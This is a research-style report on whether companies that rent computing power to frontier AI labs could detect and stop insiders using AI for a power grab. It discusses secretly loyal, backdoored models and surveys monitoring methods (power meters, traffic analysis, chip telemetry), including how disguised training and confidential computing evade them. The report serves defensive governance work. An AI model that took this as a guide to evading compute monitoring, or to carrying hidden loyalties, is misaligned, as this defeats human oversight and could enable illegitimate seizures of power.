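# Rented computing power as a check on power grabs by people inside AI labs

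## How could renting computers restrain people inside an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Building and running these models takes compute, or processing capacity, which engineers measure in chips, hours of chip time or arithmetic operations. Most frontier labs get their compute from data centers that belong to other companies. These companies include some smaller providers and hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which run data centers on a very large scale and usually rent them out. In this report, a "compute owner" is whoever owns or operates the machines a lab uses.

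The AI Now Institute (2023), a policy research group, described computing power, or compute, as a core dependency of large-scale AI and wrote that one firm or a small handful monopolise key points in the compute supply chain. It also quoted a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that said companies had spent more than 80% of their capital on compute. This dependence is mostly a commercial matter, but it could also matter politically. If insiders, meaning people with authorised access to a lab's models or machines, secretly used its AI systems to try to seize power, they would be doing so on another company's computers, and that company might notice and refuse to keep providing them. Nobody has documented such an attempt, so any judgement about this restraint has to rest on how labs and their suppliers work and on cases that only partly resemble a power grab.

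Labs use compute for training and inference. Training produces or changes a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model does well on the tasks its developers care about. Inference runs a finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing software. A training run eventually ends, but inference continues for as long as anyone wants the work done, and doing twice as much work at the same time takes roughly twice as many machines.

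Labs run some inference for themselves rather than for customers, often using new models internally for months before releasing them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives two examples. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the strategic questions very capable AI would raise. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it in April 2025. Staff can also use "helpful-only" models, which developers have trained to assist with any request, including unsafe ones. For a while, then, a lab's strongest and least restricted systems exist only inside the lab, which decides who uses them and for what.

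### The worry about exclusive access

Forethought's argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A coup can start with very few people. Forethought cites the sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. But the rest of the army has to stand aside, and the country has to function afterwards. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson recalled a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society would not cooperate. He argued that sufficiently capable AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate.

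The report describes three ways a power grab could happen. Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that obey a single leader. Developers could build AI systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to someone and later act on that person's behalf. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that others lack or do not know about, and use them to design weapons, break into computer systems or plan a political campaign. All three assume AI systems that outperform top human experts in the relevant fields, and the report states that nothing available in April 2025 came close.

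The number of AI workers a lab can run at once is its total computing capacity divided by what one copy of the model needs. Forethought assumes that a copy thinking at human speed needs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, a range of estimates for the human brain. On that assumption, an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for the average American worker, so Forethought puts the total at the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion people. This forecast is weak because it depends on AI matching the brain's efficiency by 2030, and the top of its range is ten thousand times the bottom, the same spread as in the brain estimates. It is much safer to say that more AI workers require more machines, however much computing one copy needs, and this is the part that matters for compute owners.

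Access to this workforce could narrow in stages. Labs will probably restrict dangerous capabilities, even among their own staff. A chief executive can ask for an exception, arguing that unmonitored access makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal exposure, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Senior people also influence which projects get compute, and a model often performs better with more of it. Today many researchers need the best models to do their jobs, so many people know roughly what those models can do. If AI systems took over the research, labs would lose that reason for giving wide access, and perhaps only a few executives would know what the models could do. Forethought noted that, in April 2025, no rule required a company to publicly disclose the capabilities of models it used only internally.

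Davidson argued in the AXRP interview that a head of state would have to intervene heavily in AI development to gain exclusive access, whereas a company has it by default, and that few checks on chief executives are effective in practice. Asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he said 10% and called the number "very made up". The estimate covers coups by the executive branch as well as by companies, and it shows little more than how seriously he takes the danger.

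### From missing colleagues to rented machines

Several of Forethought's remedies involve compute. It says labs should be open about who is using AI systems, for what purpose and with how much compute. Projects inside a lab that need a great deal of compute should require sign-off from more people and closer review. No single team or small group of executives should have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more machines.

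The report also recommends "vertical disintegration", which means splitting the stages of AI production among separate companies. A footnote suggests encouraging firms that specialise in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), in scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks) or in selling access to models. It also suggests discouraging labs from designing their own chips. Data centers are not among the examples. The list of people who should receive information about compute use includes the lab's employees, government officials, legislators, safety institutes and auditors, but not cloud companies. The idea that rented compute could restrain insiders therefore extends Forethought's reasoning, and the report does not test it.

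The paper observes that nobody can raise a private army in secret today, because the job takes many people and a long time. That reasoning extends naturally to rented computing power. AI could remove the need for the people, but not for chips, buildings and electricity. If the lab rents these, a plotter who no longer needs human collaborators in his own firm still needs a supplier, and so has to deal with that company's engineers, lawyers and managers.

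Another advantage of a supplier such as Microsoft is that the lab's chief executive cannot dissolve it, as he could an internal review committee. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it proposes on the way to seizing power, and puts more trust in those that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight. A supplier might also deter a leader without taking any action. Forethought suggests that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and the prospect of discovery by an outside firm makes the opportunity less clear.

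Refusing to rent computers to a lab would not stop every power grab, though. Insiders who rely on exclusive access need inference for as long as the plot lasts, so a refusal would hurt them at any stage. Plotters who build secret loyalties into a model need the lab's compute while they train it, but once an army or a ministry runs that model on its own hardware, cutting off the lab comes too late. And a president who orders the armed forces to buy AI systems that obey him needs no hidden project at a lab.

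### What has to be true for the check to work

For rented compute to stop a plot, five conditions have to hold together.

1. The compute owner sees the activity. Renting out a machine does not by itself reveal what the customer is computing.
2. The owner recognises it as misuse. This is hard even for the lab. Forethought points out that searching for software vulnerabilities looks much the same whether the aim is to repair them or to exploit them, that some steps towards a coup shade into legal activities such as lobbying, and that some patterns show up only across many sessions.
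3. The owner wants to act. The lab is a very large customer and sometimes a partner, and a false accusation would be expensive.
4. The owner can act in time. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does about 30 days of human thinking in a day, by Forethought's arithmetic; at a hundred times the speed it does about 300. A week of consultation among the owner's lawyers would then give each copy of the model somewhere between seven months and almost six years.
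5. The owner is independent of the plotters. Its own executives are not in on the plan, and the plotters have no hold over them.

The check works only if all five conditions hold, so its chance of working is the product of their individual chances, each estimated given that the earlier ones hold. If each chance is 80%, the check works about one time in three (0.8^5). The 80% figure is invented, but it shows that a restraint can be likely to hold at every step and still fail more often than not. If any one condition is certain to fail, the check fails however likely the others are to hold.

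The conditions also affect one another. An owner that is reluctant to confront its customer has little reason to build tools that would reveal a problem. Independence is also a matter of degree, since suppliers and labs in this industry usually have existing ties. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) profiled 25 leading companies along the AI supply chain and examined the relationships between all 300 possible pairs, with particular attention to vertical ties and strategic partnerships. A supplier with a stake in a lab's success may watch it more closely than one without a stake, but may also be slower to suspect wrongdoing.

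The computers' owner could prompt others to act by reporting what it had seen to the lab's board or a public authority, without switching anything off. This would help little if the owner told the wrong person, and who that is depends on who inside the lab is plotting.

### An employee, the leadership or the whole firm

The first case is a rogue employee who acts against the lab. Davidson told AXRP that the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty are probably those who do post-training, the late stage that gives a model its character and aims. They might add an extra step without reporting it, and it would help them to have accomplices on the team that tests models for hidden goals. The lab and the compute owner share an interest in stopping this, because the employee is abusing the lab's property. The lab also knows what each person's job requires, and whoever there receives a report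 of something odd from the owner has every reason to investigate. The owner provides a useful second check, but the lab has to do most of the work of catching a rogue employee.

At the other extreme, the whole firm could act together. Davidson thinks this would be hard to keep secret, because employees belong to the wider society and talk about remarkable things, and asking all of them to keep quiet about a coup would backfire. The compute owner would have nobody inside the lab to appeal to, but it would probably not be the only outsider who knew. This depends on the lab having many employees. If AI systems replaced most of the staff, the whole firm might be a dozen people, and a conspiracy among them would hardly differ from one among its leaders.

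The most important case for rented compute is one in which a lab's leaders act without the knowledge of its board and staff. Forethought regards senior executives as the most significant insider threat, since they can override the controls that would catch an engineer. They are few enough to keep a secret, and they control the lab's account with the compute owner. They or their subordinates sign the orders, decide which jobs run and answer the owner's questions.

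Suppose that the owner of the computers notices a large job it cannot explain and asks the lab about it. If a rogue employee is behind the job, the question alerts people at the lab who did not know about it and want to stop it. But if the chief executive is behind it, the lab replies that the job is a confidential research project. That answer is plausible, because the lab probably has several such projects, and the plotters now know that somebody has noticed. The owner also has no stolen password or break-in to point to, since all its records show an authorised customer using capacity it has paid for.

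Davidson told AXRP that people worried about coups inside companies and governments have to look harder at "legitimate" deployments than people worried about AI systems escaping control, who look for rogue deployments, models running where nobody approved them. This advice is uncomfortable for a compute owner, because a supplier ordinarily has a duty to follow the instructions of whoever the customer has put in charge. The owner's contract is with the company, whose board can overrule the chief executive, but the owner's staff may never deal with the board. To restrain a lab's leaders, the owner would need a way to reach directors, employees or public authorities without going through those leaders, and enough confidence in its suspicions to use it.

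## Who owns and runs the computers that frontier labs use?

A lab often gets its computing power through several companies, which differ in what they could notice and what they could stop. For example, Anthropic plans to use a data center in Nueces County, Texas. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026), Hut 8 is developing the site, the cloud provider Lambda will rent out the Nvidia chips inside it, and Anthropic will get about 350 megawatts of capacity. If someone at Anthropic misused those chips, Hut 8 would probably see only the building's electricity use, while Lambda might see which machines were busy.

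### The layers of control

A data center needs land and buildings, a power supply, chips, and people on site who install and repair them. It also needs system software, which starts and stops machines and assigns them to customers, and a scheduler, which decides which job runs on which machines. All of this needs financing. The table shows what a firm can normally see and stop if it holds only one of these layers, though contracts and security measures can change the details.

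| Layer | What its holder can see | What its holder can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Who comes and goes; total use of power and cooling | Access to the site, or the lease if its terms allow |
| Power supply | The whole site's electricity use | The whole site, unless it has another source |
| Chips (legal ownership) | Nothing, from ownership alone | Nothing directly; the owner may have a right to reclaim the chips |
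| Physical staff | Which machines are present, running or faulty | Individual machines and network cables |
| System software | Which machines are on, how busy they are and how much data they send | Individual machines, or everything the customer rents |
| Scheduler | Each job's label, size and duration, and who submitted it | A single job, while the rest keep running |
| Finance | Accounts, forecasts and payments | Future funding; running machines only through a default |

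Legal ownership of the chips gives a firm little control. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors used company filings to trace a financing vehicle that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion, and the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. Such vehicles exist to hold assets and debt, and they normally employ no engineers. This one might be able to reclaim the chips if Anthropic stopped paying, but owning them would not let it see what they were computing.

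Lenders have influence mainly over what a lab can build next. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance to pay for chips and construction, and might deliver capacity late or not at all if they lost that finance (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, 2026). That could slow a lab's growth over months or years, but a bank that became suspicious of a lab could not stop a computing job by the next day.

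An electricity company could act much faster, but only by shutting down the whole site, including the lab's service to its paying customers. Some labs and suppliers are starting to produce their own power. Anthropic has taken over orders for about 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, according to Stan's *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (2026). In West Virginia, the cloud provider Nscale owns a campus that will generate its own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic has reportedly agreed to rent 460 megawatts of computing there (ITPro, *Reports*, 2026). Nscale would hold the site, the power and the machines, giving it far more control than Hut 8 will have in Texas.

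The scheduler matters most for catching insiders because a secret project would appear there as a separate job with somebody's name on it. Anthropic has built its own software for distributing work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays Fortune's reporting on the prospectus. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that compute between research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Amazon may therefore know that ten thousand of its machines are busy, but Anthropic keeps the record of which project is using them.

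One exception is the computers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run labs' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much compute each large lab uses, notes that the lab may lack operational control over these machines and be unable to move them to research. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's fleet for running OpenAI's models may have been as much as a quarter the size of the fleet available to OpenAI itself. Insiders would find it hard to divert this capacity quietly, but they would have little reason to try while they controlled the rest of the lab's compute.

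### Who holds what in late 2026

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because it had to describe its main contracts in its prospectus. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, so its contract figures are less certain. After Microsoft's exclusive role ended, OpenAI signed large deals with Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated the value of most of these contracts and put Microsoft's at $250 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners* gives the same figure for Microsoft. Tunguz's figure for Amazon is out of date, because Amazon and OpenAI have since extended their agreement.

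In the table, SpaceXAI is the lab formerly called xAI, which SpaceX has acquired. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Lab | Main compute suppliers | Who holds the chips | Who runs the scheduler | Contracted money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google | Almost entirely the suppliers | Probably OpenAI, except where Microsoft hosts its models | By Tunguz's estimates, $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $38 billion to Amazon before the extension; $22 billion to CoreWeave |
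| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Broadcom, SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | Suppliers, and financing vehicles for some TPUs | Anthropic, except for some models that clouds host | At least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft; up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX; about $161.2 billion in Broadcom leases |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, with a little outside cloud capacity | SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | No outside contract of comparable size |
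| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | Probably Google | Google as a whole pays SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius | Mostly Meta | Probably Meta | $14.2 billion to CoreWeave, $10 billion to Google, $3 billion to Nebius and a reported $20 billion to Oracle |

These sums are hard to compare. Some of Anthropic's are minimum payments, and others are the most it might spend. Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the October prospectus and got about $782–807 billion, while NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reported a total of about $900.9 billion from a November filing. Tunguz's total for OpenAI is $1.15 trillion, but $540 billion of that is for deals with Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, which design chips. Selling a chip does not give the seller control over the building that houses it or the jobs it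 runs.

The contracts also differ in how easily either side can end them. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their arrangement on 90 days' notice after initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel the TPU leases except after a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus.

### Announced capacity and running capacity

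Most of the machines in these contracts are not yet running, so insiders cannot misuse them. Data-center companies usually measure capacity by the electricity it needs. OpenAI reported that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*, OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave came to more than 20 gigawatts, over ten times what it was using. The true gap may be smaller because the total might count some capacity twice. For example, a chip that Nvidia supplies could end up in a data center that Oracle runs.

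Anthropic has also signed for much more computing power than it runs. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) cites a count by The Information that puts the total at 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months. Anthropic was running about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A single agreement with Amazon in April 2026 was for up to 5 gigawatts, more than three times as much, going by the figures in Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

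The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a rival with an interest in how the figure looked. Epoch AI uses it with wide error bars and notes a tension with reported spending. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

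Because chips vary in efficiency, Epoch AI converts every fleet into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. For OpenAI, it starts with the reported power, uses Nvidia's sales to work out which Nvidia chips the company probably added each year, and adds up their processing speeds. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

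For the other labs, the central estimates are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 635,000 for SpaceXAI. The DeepMind figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google also uses AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show, and does not publish how much of its compute the lab gets. Meta's figure is uncertain for the same reason.

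Counting only the machines already running changes which suppliers seem important. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That was around 40% of Anthropic's estimated fleet, so a decision by Amazon about this one site would have greatly affected Anthropic. By contrast, Nscale's $44.6 billion contract gives it no practical hold over Anthropic yet, because the West Virginia campus will not open until the end of 2027.

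### Labs that rent from rivals

Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of a second site. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, which competes directly with Anthropic. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100 equivalents, nearly a quarter of the size of Anthropic's entire fleet a few months earlier. Google, which has its own frontier lab, has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX.

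Similar ties exist across the rest of the industry. OpenAI and Meta both have contracts with Google. CNA reported that Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A lab that rents from a competitor has an ordinary commercial reason to keep its research plans from the supplier. It would want to run its own scheduler and tell the supplier as little as possible about each job, even if nobody inside the lab had anything sinister to hide.

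### Which labs have an outside owner?

Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI, and normally control the physical machines and the system software too. The labs control the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, for most of their own work. A cloud partner can therefore usually shut down machines but cannot easily identify which job should be stopped.

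Anthropic is moving some of this boundary through a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners will supply the property, power and day-to-day operation of data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. For example, it has taken a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Outsiders would still own and staff the buildings, but if Anthropic also ran the system software, no cloud company would be able to watch or stop individual machines remotely.

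Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta's lab each belong to a company that owns most of the machines the lab uses. Epoch AI's central estimates are that, at the end of 2025, Meta's lab rented about 9% of its compute and SpaceXAI got about 10% of its compute from outside the two main SpaceX sites. Meta's rented share will probably rise as its cloud contracts take effect. The chips that Google is renting from SpaceX equal about 8% of the AI compute that Google had running at the end of 2025. Outside suppliers could watch or cut off these portions, but an insider could avoid those suppliers by using the parent company's own machines.

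## What can a compute owner see of a lab's work?

A cloud company knows how many machines it has rented to a lab and roughly how hard they are working, but it normally does not read the code or data on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out how much a provider can learn within those limits, based on providers' published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

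The paper aims to help governments enforce rules on AI developers. It proposes that compute providers play a role similar to that of banks, which already check their customers and act against illegal payments. Providers would have four roles. As a securer, a provider would protect models and data from theft with guards, locks and firewalls. As a record keeper, it would track who used which machines and when. As a verifier, it would check who its customers are and whether their activity matches what they have declared. As an enforcer, it would limit or withdraw computing power from customers who break the rules.

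Security does little against insiders, because they already have permission to be in the system. Records could help investigators reconstruct a plot afterwards. To expose a plot while it is under way, the compute owner would have to verify what the lab is doing, and the owner can verify only what it can measure.

Heim and colleagues argued that providers can determine the type of a large job, such as training or inference, and how much compute it has used from non-confidential data, most of which they already hold. They judged that providers could not check the particular code or data behind a job without looking at it directly.

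Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI computing into four levels of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Billing records were ready for use. So were programs that recognise types of job, as long as the customer cooperates. Tamper-resistant counters inside chips, which would record every calculation, still needed years of development.

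### Contracts, bills and chip-hours

The contract gives the owner the customer's legal name, the kind and number of chips, and the rental dates. Know-your-customer checks would add little, since the owner already knows that the customer is, for example, Anthropic or OpenAI. The owner does not know which team or person at the lab is using the machines.

Bills show which hardware the customer had and for how long. Heim and colleagues considered these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. But a bill reveals less when a lab reserves hardware for months, because the lab pays the same whether the machines sit idle, serve the lab's own users or run a secret project.

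The owner can use the same records to estimate how much computing a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, how long the customer had them, and the share of top speed that real jobs typically reach. Suppose a customer has 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of top speed. The total is about 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

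No single job can be larger than this total. The owner can therefore rule out a great deal for a small customer, since nobody can secretly train a frontier model on a hundred chips, but very little for a frontier lab. The 10,000 chips in the example would be less than 1% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

### Power draw

During training, thousands of chips work in step. Roughly once a second, they pause their calculations to exchange results, so a site's electricity use rises and falls in a regular pattern. During inference, the chips handle requests that arrive at different times, so electricity use doesn't follow this pattern.

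Data-center engineers already have to plan for the difference in power use between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of power capacity free for extra servers, because all the chips draw peak power at the same time, while inference left about 21%.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single electricity meter for a whole site could reveal training. The study simulated a data center that was supposed to be running inference and used a program to look for training's repeating pattern in power use, even when the pattern's speed drifted. Using five minutes of readings at a time, the program identified at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of cases with no main training run. The meter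 needed to take only two readings a second.

The researchers also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. Against the most effective method, the program missed the training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a full day it still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training tests, this method took 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

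These results come from simulated electricity data, and real sites may be messier. Other machines with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. A bigger limitation for detecting insider plots is that the program looks for a site's main job. In the simulation, one job took 90% of the AI machines' peak power, and the rest went to four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. These smaller jobs ran whether or not the main job was training. A secret project that used 1% of a site would be part of this background, and someone might need only fine-tuning to plant a hidden loyalty in an existing model.

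### Network traffic

An owner that runs the network can see which machines exchange data, even if it cannot read what they send. This partly makes up for not controlling the scheduler. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool that providers can use to diagnose slow training jobs on rented machines. Chips exchange data only with others in the same job, so the provider can work out which chips belong to which job by listing which ones communicated over about a minute and grouping those with any connection.

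An owner with such a tool could tell that 5,000 chips had begun working together on Tuesday night, but not who had started the job or why. The tool also misses traffic that stays inside one machine. If each copy of a model fits on a single machine, the copies may hardly need to communicate with each other, so a large inference project could look like hundreds of unrelated machines.

Traffic can also hint at what AI systems are doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), researchers recorded encrypted messages between groups of AI agents and the cloud-hosted models they used. A classifier using all the traffic measurements correctly identified a group's task about 85% of the time. Using only the pattern of the work, without the size of the messages, it was right between 54% and 59% of the time. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

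This is an impressive result for messages that nobody could read, but the classifier chose from a fixed set of tasks and had examples to learn from. A compute owner would face an open-ended range of work and has no recorded traffic from past AI-assisted coups for comparison. A lab that ran the agents and the models on the same machines would also send less of this traffic over a network the owner can watch.

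### Hardware counters

AI chips report measurements such as their power draw, temperature and memory use. Heim and colleagues found that some providers already collected these readings. They cited a classifier, trained on data from a computing cluster at MIT, that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. They doubted that such classifiers would do as well in a commercial data center, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

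In April 2026, Ansari also cautioned that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguised their work, and that their accuracy fell when a customer spread its training over several providers.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be detected when it is disguised. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including ordinary training, disguised training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. They recorded nine standard measurements every second and used them to build a classifier that detects whether a chip is training a model. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time.

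The classifier was then tested on types of disguise that were new to it. Its average accuracy was 95.2% when the people designing the disguise could not study the classifier. When they could, it identified between 43% and 87% of the training. It did best on disguised jobs that used several chips at once, identifying at least 99.6% of them. The classifier can recognize training partly because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running a model on it.

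These experiments largely resolve Ansari's first doubt for small jobs. None used more than eight chips, while a frontier training run uses many thousands, and none covered the case of a lab splitting one job among several clouds.

The classifier is also more useful to a regulator than to a compute owner. If a treaty forbids large training runs, detecting one is reason enough for alarm. But a frontier lab trains models every day, so the owner learns little from detecting training on some of its chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect that providers would also make such a classifier less sensitive than a regulator would, to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

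More detailed measurements can distinguish one kind of inference from another. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that did this with 87–93% accuracy, but collecting the data increased the work of running each job by 1,200% to 5,300%. A lab would notice machines running more than ten times slower and would not pay for them.

The owner also has to trust the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that whoever controls the software that reads the counters could invent the values or replay old ones from a harmless job. They instead clamped a separate sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

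They then tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each one after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, which rose to at least 98% when they added a special rule. A compute owner already has the site access that a regulator would need to install such sensors. But the experiment covered one chip, and fitting sensors to hundreds of thousands would be a large project.

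### Code and data

A provider could learn most about a job's purpose from its code and data. According to Heim and colleagues, providers access these only with the customer's permission, when they need to in order to keep their machines working, or when the law compels them. Providers typically also audit their employees' access, including who looked, when, and whether they were authorised.

Each exception could matter in an insider case, but none is easy to use. If the lab's leaders were plotting, whoever could give permission would probably answer to them. An engineer repairing a fault might notice something strange, but only by luck. Legal orders can give broad access. In 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. But somebody has to suspect a plot before asking for an order, and measurements of power use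 and network traffic would provide little evidence of one.

### How the type of service changes the view

What a compute owner can measure depends on how much of the software the owner runs. Heim and colleagues focus on rented hardware and do not analyze services that offer ready-made models, so the table combines their account with inferences about who controls each part of the system.

| Service | Software the owner runs | What the owner can measure | What it normally cannot see |
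|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model service | The system that runs the lab's model for cloud customers | Each request's account, time and size | What the lab does on other machines; the text of requests, if the owner has agreed not to read it |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor, which divides physical machines among customers | Each machine's load, storage and network traffic | Code and data, unless one of the exceptions applies |
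| Bare-metal servers | Little or nothing on the server itself | Power draw, hardware faults and traffic between servers | Any counters that only the lab's software can read |
| Campus leased to one tenant | Possibly none, if the tenant runs the machines and network | The site's power and cooling, and who comes and goes | Which machines are busy, and with what |

A compute owner that runs a hypervisor has privileged access to the machine, so it could technically inspect a customer's memory, and only its policies and contracts prevent it from doing so. On a bare-metal server, the lab installs its own operating system, so the owner has to rely on measurements taken from outside the server.

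On a leased campus, the main electricity meter measures only the lab's power use. The owner could therefore apply a method like that of Kimpson and colleagues without first separating the lab's use from other customers', as it would have to on a shared site. But it would still have only a single reading for all the lab's jobs together.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses protections built into the chips to hide a lab's models and data from the company that owns the machines. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia extended this protection from ordinary processors to AI chips with its Hopper generation, and that customers can use it without rewriting their applications.

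1. During manufacture, the chipmaker builds a secret key into the chip, which can then sign statements that others can check.
2. The main processor starts the lab's virtual machine in a protected area of memory. It encrypts this memory with keys that the owner's software never holds.
3. The hardware records a digital fingerprint of the software that it has loaded and signs it. The AI chip produces a signed report about its own state.
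4. The lab checks these reports against the manufacturers' credentials. The AI chip releases the keys for the session only if the checks succeed.
5. The lab loads its model and data. The hardware encrypts everything that passes between the main processor and the AI chips, and between one AI chip and another.

Without this protection, an owner who controls the hypervisor could read the model and every prompt, but refrains as a matter of policy. With it, the owner would see only encrypted data and would have nothing readable to hand over under a court order. Heim and colleagues present this as a benefit for customers who worry about government access, but it would also protect plotters from an investigation that went through the cloud company.

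The protection used to be impractical for large AI jobs. Ansari wrote that it did not yet work across several AI chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, have since run it on eight newer Nvidia chips in one machine. With the protection on, well-configured inference was 1–3% slower and training was 10–13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. They also did not test jobs spread over several machines, which is how frontier models are trained.

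For inference, then, a lab could hide its work from the owner with very little overhead. Nvidia's detailed profiling tools are disabled in this mode, but Asad and Grunseid found that protected jobs used about as much energy as unprotected ones, so the owner should still learn something from measuring power. Bills and chip-hours would not change either. The owner might also be able to attack the hardware physically, since the machines are in its own building and, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), makers of these systems have accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. But attacking a customer's encryption on a suspicion would be a drastic step.

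The same hardware could let a lab prove selected facts to the owner. They would agree on a small program that checks something about a job, such as which safety test it ran or whether it used a forbidden set of data. The lab would run this program inside the protected area, and the hardware would sign the program's fingerprint together with its result. The owner could then confirm that the result came from the agreed program, without seeing the model or data. Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated this for commercial use, and two years later Ansari still rated it as needing research and development.

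Even if such proofs worked, a lab's leaders could leave a secret job out of them. The owner could detect the omission by comparing the chip-hours used by the proven jobs with the total it billed. If signed reports accounted for 95% of the computing, the owner could ask about the other 5%, which would be about 60,000 H100 equivalents for a fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025.

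## Would an insider's secret project stand out?

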